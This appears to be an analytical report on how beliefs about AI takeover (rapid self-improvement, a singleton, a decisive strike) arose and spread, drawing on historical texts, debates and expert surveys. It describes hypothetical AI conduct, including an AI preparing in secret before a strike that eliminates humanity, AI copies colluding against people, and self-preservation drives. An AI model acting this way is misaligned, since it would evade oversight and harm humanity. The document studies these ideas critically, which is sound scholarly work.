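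Vinge's paper has no singleton, however, and its argument depends on competition. He argued that governments could not stop the technology, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Strict safety rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He also expected future minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make it hard to say how many agents there were.

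In 1998, Robin Hanson organized a debate on the paper. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Thirteen did, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits.

The comments treated the three beliefs as separate questions. Yudkowsky, who was about 19, wrote that a self-improving AI's whole ascent could take a fraction of a second. He asked whether the world would then contain more than one agent, but didn't answer. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing superintelligences, but he said so only in a parenthesis and gave no reason.

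Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, came closest to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage when he considered "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every competing project, and willing to seize control even if desperate groups might retaliate irrationally. The technology would also have to be one that no other technology could stop, nor even simple measures such as hiding. Sandberg thought AI was unlikely to meet these conditions because rival groups and early prototypes would already exist. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had not allowed the United States to control their development worldwide.

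When Bostrom defined the singleton in 2005, writing up informal remarks from 2002, he cited neither Good nor Yudkowsky. He credited Drexler's book on nanotechnology for the idea that a breakthrough could give one agency a decisive lead. He took one of his reasons for wanting a singleton, that it could prevent a wasteful race to colonize space, from a model by Hanson. He also said that cryptography might make some singletons less likely by hindering centralized control. But he asserted the link from AI to a singleton without explaining why the leader's advantage would be decisive.

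The beliefs appeared together in Yudkowsky's blog posts in late 2008. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a plan for an academic article, lists "Total Nano Domination", "Singletons Rule OK" and "Hard Takeoff" among the posts to draw on. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either level off or grow explosively, because a steady, moderate climb would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. "Singletons Rule OK" mainly argued that people need not fear a singleton, rather than that one is likely.

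Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied arguments for most of the missing links. Where Good had been certain of an explosion, Bostrom made the speed depend on two unknown quantities:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI doubles the effort, progress becomes twice as fast if the remaining improvements are no harder, but continues at the same rate if they are twice as hard.

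Bostrom then asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and, separately, whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. He discussed why the United States had not tried to rule the world while it alone had nuclear weapons, and suggested that an AI might lack some of the motives that make human organizations hold back. He also described a takeover in which an AI improves itself, prepares in secret and finally acts openly, perhaps beginning with a "strike" that eliminates humanity. He gave the least argument for this part, which assumes that the AI already has "superpowers" in strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research and describes what it could do with them.

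### A small circle of authors

The people who combined these beliefs knew one another for years. Hanson was on the Extropians list from its launch in 1991, Bostrom joined in 1995, and Yudkowsky took part as a teenager. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and Bostrom later became one of its advisers. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which contains two chapters by Yudkowsky. In 2012, Muehlhauser described *Superintelligence*, then in preparation, as an attempt to sum up a decade of work, some of it unpublished, by the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Treating the book as independent confirmation of Yudkowsky's views would therefore count some of the same work twice.

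According to Muehlhauser, members of the Extropians mailing list proposed many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public, but subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. As a result, nobody can fully reconstruct who thought of which idea.

Belonging to the list didn't make people agree. Hanson and Sandberg read the same messages as Yudkowsky but expected the leaders' advantage to be much smaller than he did. Max More, one of the founders of the Extropian movement, doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met for another debate decades later. Yudkowsky still regarded advanced AI as a major threat to human existence, while other participants emphasized the danger of not building it. If this cluster of beliefs about takeover spread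 through social contact, it probably did so later, in communities that formed around Yudkowsky's writing.

### Arguments, conclusions and questions

A reader can take an argument from a text, or only its conclusion, or only the questions it raises. Someone who has learned the argument for foom can notice a missing premise, replace a bad example or say which discovery would make the argument fail. Chalmers, for example, identified the assumption that smarter designers can produce proportionally smarter designs. Someone who has learned only the conclusion tends to repeat the source's examples, vocabulary and omissions along with it.

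People who take their questions from the same text may still disagree about the answers. Everyone in the 1998 discussion considered what would happen after AI reached human level, because Vinge's paper had raised the question. In his answer, More argued that even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments and would need slower people to cooperate. Yudkowsky began *Singularity Analysis*, a long page, as a response to the discussion, and in it he quoted More's doubts and tried to answer them. An author who revises a case to meet objections is reasoning about it, whether or not the answers are good.

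Researchers can look for such traces systematically by following citations. In 2009, the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped the citations between medical papers that dealt with a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscles and injures them. His map covered 242 papers and 675 citations. Authors had cited supportive evidence far more than contrary evidence, and papers without new data had made the claim look better established. In some cases, a hypothesis came to be treated as fact only because later authors cited it as one.

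Nobody appears to have mapped writing on AI risk in the same way, but quotations of Good's passage suggest what such a study might find. Good called his paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", but Gizmodo introduces the passage as "a simple and elegant proof" that is rarely left out of discussions of the subject. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, credits Good with first pointing out in 1965 what might happen when machines increase their own intelligence, although he had written about it in 1959.

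Some later sources also passed on Good's claim without its condition. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge and the Scientific American review quote this condition, but the New Statesman and the quotation website organism.earth end the quotation before it.

But when two texts both leave out Good's condition, that is only weak evidence of copying, since his sentence has a natural stopping point just before it. Suppose half of the writers who work from Good's paper stop there. Everyone who copies a shortened quotation will also leave out the condition, so the omission is only twice as likely from a copier. An odd mistake is much stronger evidence. One online version of Vinge's paper misquotes Good as writing "any any man". If half of the people who copy from that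 version keep the slip, and one in 1,000 people who work from the original happen to make it, the doubled word is 500 times as likely in a quotation copied from that version as in one taken from the original.

The same reasoning applies to examples. Sandberg and Bostrom both discussed the American nuclear monopoly, but it is such an obvious case of a technological lead that they could easily have thought of it independently. It would be stronger evidence of a shared source if many believers in a decisive strike described an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, as Yudkowsky did, and few suggested any other method.

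### What readers say the texts did to them

Some readers have described being convinced almost immediately. Yudkowsky recalled reading Vinge's remark that extrapolation breaks down once people create intelligences greater than their own. He had "a vast feeling of 'Yep. He's right'" and knew he would spend the rest of his life on the subject. Muehlhauser reacted similarly to Good's paragraph, which he read before he knew what "the Singularity" meant, and wondered how he could have missed the implication.

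These accounts somewhat favour the shared-reasoning explanation, because both men responded to an argument before they belonged to the community. But according to the same accounts, both were convinced before they had examined the objections. The passages that convinced them also contain only the first of the three beliefs. Muehlhauser could not have learned about a singleton or a decisive strike from Good's paragraph, so he must have worked those out later or found them in other texts.

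Other readers were not persuaded by these texts. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who has written at length about threats to civilization. Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

Reading the old texts as history can also weaken their influence. Garfinkel read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to understand the origins of the AI risk community. He came away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised, and his criticism of Yudkowsky grew out of this reading. One commenter on Muehlhauser's history of the field wrote that it had reduced their "hero worship" of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%. The commenter didn't mention becoming less worried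 about AI, and a person can admire an author less and still share the author's beliefs.

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI systems that seek power, argued in a 2024 post that the field was partly founded on confused ideas. He traced one of them to *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom describes reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through rewards, as typically creating a system that seeks to maximize its reward. Turner replied that in modern methods the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the system, and that a trained system need not seek reward. This criticism concerns an AI's goals, so it affects the singleton and the strike more than foom, since an AI might improve itself very quickly without seeking to rule anyone.

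In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky rebuilt part of the case without superintelligence, assuming instead AI systems with roughly human abilities. He estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies, working together against humanity, might win even if none were smarter than a capable person. His argument supports something like a decisive strike without foom, though it adds the assumption that the copies would cooperate. Readers who had merely copied Bostrom's conclusion would have had little reason to replace superintelligence with many human-level systems.

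### The books and scenarios of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still centres on the decisive strike. Barnett and colleagues quote passages from the book that distinguish a time "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, from a time "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers need methods that work "after", even though they can test them only "before".

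The book relies less on foom than Yudkowsky's early writing did. In an online appendix, he and Soares consider the objection that AI might improve slowly, and compare AI systems to dragons that people are trying to enslave. They argue that however slowly the dragons grow up, the mature ones will "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Because there are many dragons, the comparison doesn't require a singleton either, at least before a takeover, but it assumes that the dragons would side with one another against people. But one of the book's three parts is a story about a single AI, named Sable, so a reader who remembers the story better than the appendix may still come away with the older picture.

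Barnett and colleagues reply that developers made AI much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by fixing problems in one version after another. This answers the dragon comparison only if weak systems would show their problems rather than behave well until they became strong.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, keeps foom but changes the other two beliefs. An American company automates its own AI research, and its systems go from superhuman programming to superintelligence in less than a year. In one of the two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal and create a joint successor, so the singleton comes from a merger between rivals. The AI waits until 2030 to kill people with biological weapons, after governments have let it build a large robot economy and it already has most of the power that a strike is supposed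 to win. In the other ending, the company slows down and makes its AI safe, but a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain the ability to take over even without foom. He has thus defended a similar conclusion assuming both a slow and a fast takeoff. He may have found two good arguments for it, or he may have been more attached to the conclusion than to either argument. He publicly admitted a big mistake in the earlier argument, which suggests that he was at least checking his reasoning.

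Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* departs further from the old bundle. It still expects rapid, AI-driven progress but treats a takeover as one of many problems that could arrive faster than institutions can handle them. It recommends acting now to prevent "extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power", which would make little sense if a singleton followed almost automatically from an intelligence explosion. It also expects some problems to arrive before an aligned superintelligence could help solve them, so people would face a series of decisions during the explosion.

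## What surveys show about deference, familiarity and group membership

Surveys reach more typical readers than those who publish accounts of how an essay affected them, but researchers have rarely asked directly about foom, the singleton and the decisive strike. They have asked about related matters, such as when advanced AI will arrive, whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI and how likely AI is to ruin the future, so their results are only indirect evidence about this cluster of beliefs.

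### Whom forum users say they rely on

Clarke and McCaffary surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in October 2022 for *Deference on AI timelines*. They advertised the survey on the forum and let anyone reply. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on when advanced AI would arrive.

The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down. When Clarke and McCaffary gave more points to first choices than to second and third choices, the order changed slightly but the overall pattern stayed the same.

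Cotra had at least twice as many mentions as Yudkowsky, who should have been well ahead of her if forum users had taken their opinions mainly from him. Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions, putting Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy group and Yudkowsky in a group with MIRI. The Open Philanthropy group must have had more mentions, because MIRI had at most about half as many as Yudkowsky, so Cotra alone had more than the two combined. A community that took its picture of a takeover from Open Philanthropy's forecasters, who in Scott Alexander's account expected a handover to many AIs, would have a weak cluster of beliefs about a sudden takeover, or none.

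The results are still consistent with the beliefs having spread socially from several sources. Apart from the respondents themselves, five people dominated the list, not far from the ten Clarke warned about.

Respondents may also have deferred more than they reported. Having your own view is prestigious on these forums, and one commenter thought that even anonymous respondents might avoid admitting to themselves that they lacked one. The commenter suggested reading the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. Another user thought they had probably named their own view on the form, but in hindsight described that view as confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them.

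Deference can also be indirect. Suppose that 30 respondents name themselves and 20 name Cotra, but half of those who name themselves got her dates from friends. Then 35 people are relying on Cotra, and only 15 have a view of their own. Respondents who named a less popular forecaster could also be relying on Cotra, if that forecaster had relied on her.

The survey provides little evidence about who shaped beliefs about takeovers, because respondents were asked only about dates, a topic on which Cotra's forecasting framework made her a natural person to name. The results are evidence that Yudkowsky was not the community's only authority on timelines, but he may still have been its main authority on what happens afterwards.

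### What familiarity with safety concepts can show

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed people outside the forums. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

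Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. The statement about turning AIs off is the most relevant to the idea of a decisive strike, since an AI that people can always turn off cannot take over. Field didn't ask how fast AI would improve or whether one system would dominate.

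Beliefs within each cluster are only loosely correlated. For example, the belief that human-level AI is too far away to worry about had a correlation of 0.33 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. One answer therefore accounted for about 11% of the variation in the other.

The average answers differed more between professions on some statements than on others.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
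|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three professions nearly agreed about whether AIs would try to preserve themselves, but disagreed sharply about whether people could stop them. Whether a sudden takeover could succeed depends on the second question. Safety researchers may have reached their answer by thinking harder about it, or they may have learned it from one another.

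People who knew the safety literature were more concerned. One term in Field's survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying in operation. Familiarity with this term correlated at −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn AIs off and at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated. The correlations were weaker for the better-known "AI alignment problem", at −0.12 and −0.10. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

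But the correlation would also appear if concern led people to read about AI. Suppose 40 of 200 engineers are worried about AI. Half of the worried engineers look up instrumental convergence, as do a tenth of the others, and nobody changes their mind. Selection alone would then produce a survey in which 20 of the 36 engineers who know the term are worried (56%), compared with 20 of the 164 who don't (12%).

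Persuasion could produce almost the same figures. Suppose 12% of the engineers were worried at first, 36 chosen at random then read about the idea, and the argument convinced half of the unworried readers. About 56% of the readers would then be worried, compared with 12% of everyone else. The figures would be the same if the newly worried readers had ignored the argument and adopted the opinion of the friend who recommended the reading, which is closer to indoctrination. Field's survey recorded what people knew and believed at one time, so it cannot show which of these happened.

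A better measure of Yudkowsky's influence might have been familiarity with "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Field asked about the term but left it out of the chart relating familiarity to beliefs. Only 8% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, so the comparison would have depended on about nine people.

About 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs, which is part of the idea of instrumental convergence. Yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is mild evidence that people can arrive at one part of the takeover story without the community's literature, though they may have met the idea in films or the news.

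The safety researchers are a particular weakness of the sample. There were only about ten, most of them from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field carried out the survey. Apparently just seven responded to the nine statements, since their average on each is a multiple of one-seventh. They were both unusually familiar with the concepts and unusually concerned, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Recalculating it without them would show whether it also holds among ordinary machine-learning researchers.

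### An experiment with four readings

Field also ran a small experiment, the study's only causal evidence. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the nine statements again. Three passages warned about technology and were by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, did not discuss human-level AI or extinction and served as a baseline.

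Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *WIRED* article produced similar responses. Field took this resistance to change as evidence that the two clusters are robust worldviews.

The experiment supports only weak conclusions. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, whereas a believer in foom may have spent months reading Yudkowsky and arguing with friends, and the experiment would not detect an effect that builds up that slowly. The result does count against the idea that a single short warning converts experts, as Good's paragraph seems to have converted Muehlhauser, though experts who have already heard such warnings have less to learn from another one.

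### Differences between employers

Familiarity cannot explain disagreement among people who all work on the subject. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The recipients were people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and people who had recently left OpenAI.

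Survey respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for humanity doing too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, although nearly all the respondents must have known the main arguments.

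Answers about AI systems failing to do what people intended varied with employer.

| Group | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named | 45% | 35% |

This is what the social-origin explanation predicts of Yudkowsky's own organization. But only five respondents said they worked there, and others who did may not have said so. MIRI may also have hired people who already agreed with it, or its staff may have been persuaded by spending more time on good arguments. Bensinger didn't ask what they had believed before they joined. His question about AI also covered much more than a sudden takeover.

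In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organizations would assign a probability above 10% to something close to the first question in his survey. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did so, or 58%. He thought opinions had partly shifted since 2017, but his original claim now looked doubtful to him. He may have overestimated because the people he talked to were more worried than his field as a whole.

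Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) got much lower numbers in a similar survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the average was 23%, although Clarke and his colleagues counted more kinds of catastrophe than Bensinger had.

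MIRI's share of the respondents explains only part of the gap. One of the 43 people who named an employer in Clarke and colleagues' survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Without those five, the average answer to Bensinger's second question would fall only from about 40% to 35%. Clarke and colleagues also offered fourteen answers below 10% and just two above 90%, which may have contributed to the gap by making low probabilities seem more normal.

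Clarke and colleagues also asked researchers which of five well-known scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse, was most likely. Their answers differed considerably. A community that had absorbed a single takeover story from its founders should have agreed more.

More recent interviews are more directly relevant to foom. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, though the researchers disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

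Company researchers may know more, because they see systems before the public does. But people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to join an AI company, where they then work with colleagues who expect it too. The sample also had ties to the safety community, since ten interviewees came through recommendations or contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers tried to offset this by asking for recommendations of people who might disagree.

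The interviews contain some evidence that participants reasoned from one takeover belief towards another. Participants most often worried about concentrated power and about progress speeding up out of public view. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI systems that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. Twelve participants mentioned the advantage a company would lose by helping its competitors, and ten mentioned limited computing power, which a company could use either to serve customers or for its own research.

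This reasoning leads from rapid self-improvement towards a single dominant company without assuming that intelligence can be turned into every kind of power. It also draws on practical knowledge of the industry, which someone who had only memorized Bostrom's conclusion wouldn't need. But the dominant company would still be far from a singleton, because governments and rival companies could restrain it.

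### Community members on forecasting panels

Group membership also matters when researchers compare "experts" with other forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity for experts on these threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people took part. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

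About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the report released with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts' fields included nuclear weapons, biology and climate as well as AI, so the share among AI experts alone may have differed. Meetup attendance is also a rough measure of membership, because someone might go once out of curiosity and a devoted LessWrong reader might never go.

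An invented example shows how much the difference in attendance could matter. Suppose that everyone who had attended a meetup put the risk above 3%, as did 14% of everyone else. With 42% attendance, half of the AI experts would be above 3%, so their median would be 3%. With 9% attendance, only about 22% of the superforecasters would be above 3%. A large gap could therefore appear even if expertise made no difference. Comparing AI experts who had attended with those who hadn't would show how much of the real gap came from membership.

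The recruiting made such an imbalance likely. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said his team contacted laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked its professional networks to forward the invitation. He called the result "in many ways a convenience sample". About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter guessed that the experts who joined such an unusual project were especially open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI might kill everyone.

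Superforecasters can influence one another too. They were better than the experts at predicting other participants' answers, but only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. So their agreement that the risk is low may also be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

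The two groups also had the same reading material. A commenter pointed out that the organizers had given participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to that figure. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had copied the structure of a forecast by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and put in their own numbers.

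*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Strong believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, much as Bensinger had with his colleagues. People could easily make this mistake because they mostly talk to others who share their worries, or because they find an argument so convincing that they expect everyone else to accept it.

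Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too. This correlation fits Samuel's broader idea of a worldview, perhaps one in which civilization is fragile. It also fits involvement in effective altruism, whose members worry about all three threats. Views about intelligence don't obviously explain it. Karger suggested another possibility, that people expect AI to make the other threats worse. Someone who thinks AI will help terrorists design viruses has a good reason to give high estimates for both AI and engineered diseases.

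The sceptics don't have a clearly better record on AI either. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the predictions that had come due, it found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about threats to humanity.

In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had referred the concerned participants. The groups therefore differed in both opinion and social circle, so the study can't show which produced the other.

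Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Learning the answer to the best short-term question they could find, one that would be settled by 2030, would have closed only about one percentage point of this gap on average. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group expected a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics expected 30%. So the two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming and might eventually do enormous harm, and disagreed mainly about how soon.

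## Dissenters inside the community and converts from outside it

People who publicly change their minds, or who belong to a community but reject its best-known ideas, often leave a dated record of their reasons, which a single survey can't provide. If membership alone made the three takeover beliefs go together, insiders would rarely accept one and reject another, and outsiders would rarely come to hold all three. Most people with such records are prominent, so their cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary members change their minds.

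### Hanson and the 2008 debate

Robin Hanson was socially an insider. He had been on the Extropians mailing list with Yudkowsky, and both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they debated foom in late 2008. Scott Alexander, who had discovered the community a few months earlier, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that thousands of readers watched. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011.

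Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, with many people improving many technologies over decades, but he also expected economic growth to become much faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a reader who sided with Yudkowsky, quotes Hanson's prediction that the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, rather than one project, because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy.

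In the comments on *What I Think If Not Why*, one person noted that if an AI became visible halfway through a two-year foom, the world might have a year to destroy it. Another, replying to Hanson, said that the subject was still a "local foom", and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. A two-year rise is too slow to count as foom under this report's definition, but it could still produce a singleton if one project kept it secret.

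Hanson rejected foom, and with it the usual route to a singleton and a strike. His views still fit the correlation, because a person who rejects all three beliefs adds to it just as a person who accepts all three does. But his case shows that years of contact with the founders were not enough to pass the beliefs on.

Admiring Hanson didn't always lead readers to share his doubts either. The reader who wrote *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* expressed "huge respect" for his rationality but found his arguments ineffective. The reader had belonged to Yudkowsky's camp for a while, so loyalty to Yudkowsky may have outweighed respect for Hanson. The arguments may also have seemed weak.

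In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Hanson suggested asking people who worry about AI risk what percentage of those who agree with them that the risk is big do so for the same reasons. A high percentage would fit the shared-reasoning explanation, although people can also learn the same reasons from the same essay.

### Christiano's mixed position

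Paul Christiano is a better test because he accepted part of the bundle. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a very intelligent AI before anyone builds an extraordinarily intelligent one. The earlier AI will already transform the economy and provide almost as much military power as the later one, which would therefore arrive in a world that already had strong defenders. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which is still very fast by historical standards. He gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

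Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. The increase in the number of neurons from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees was similar to the increase from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies try to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early. Alexander compared chimpanzees to a company with brilliant products but no sales department. Its sales would soar once it hired some salespeople, but few companies that want to make money would forget to hire them.

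They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days, not five years, and that in a chain reaction a multiplication factor of 1.001 gives very different results from one of 0.999. Alexander thought Yudkowsky's view required large gaps in usefulness between successive AI systems. He saw no particular evidence for such gaps, since weak systems were already helping programmers a little.

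Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, begins with 19 points of agreement. Christiano's position on the three beliefs was mixed.

| Belief | What Christiano accepted | What he rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Foom | AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years, or possibly months | There is a crucial threshold at which AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself" |
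| Singleton | AI systems could permanently take control from people | A developer could easily take over the world in secret, with little effective response from governments |
| Decisive strike | There is a good chance of an abrupt "coup" that people have little opportunity to resist | One AI will probably overpower a largely unchanged world with nanotechnology |

Christiano thought that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would have either killed people in "more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. He thus still believed in something close to a decisive strike, but not that a single AI would carry it out. This is the split one would expect if the beliefs were connected by reasoning. Someone who denies that self-improvement has a threshold has less reason to expect one system to leave all the others behind, but many systems could still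 stage a coup together.

This is fairly strong evidence that a member of the community can assess the beliefs one at a time. It is weaker evidence about why he kept the ones he did, because he stated most of his disagreements without argument and could have picked up some of the beliefs he kept from the people around him.

### Readers who moved, and which way

Garfinkel saw people move towards slow takeoffs after reading new arguments. They were not following Yudkowsky, who had not changed his view, but they may have been following Christiano, who was also widely respected.

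The best evidence comes from readers who already knew what Christiano believed. They learned nothing new from his conclusion, so any change in their views probably came from his reasons. One such LessWrong reader became *less* inclined to expect a slow takeoff after reading the 2018 essay, because they had expected a more convincing case from someone who had thought about it so much. Another reader moved towards Christiano's view, mainly because of a point about chimpanzees that they hadn't considered before. Both were responding to the quality of the argument, but two comments can't show how most readers responded.

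A person's own reasoning can also conflict with their deference to others. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong discussion from 2019, one commenter basically accepted the arguments for a slow takeoff but had not fully adopted the conclusion, because many people still believed in a fast one. The person who started the discussion was giving those people less weight the longer they failed to answer. A MIRI researcher said that the institute had not had time to write a proper response and that its silence did not mean agreement. Readers who took the silence as evidence were still indirectly relying on MIRI's judgment.

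Yudkowsky debated Christiano in late 2021, and opinion then moved toward Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about 4% to 69%. In a small survey by Rafael Harth, readers placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median rose from 5 to 7. Yudkowsky had done most of the arguing, while Christiano had mainly tried to pin down a prediction they could bet on, so the shift could reflect the arguments or the effect of hearing more from an admired writer. But if the community had already taken its views on takeoff from Yudkowsky, the median would not have started in the middle of the scale.

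### Karnofsky, Hinton and Bengio

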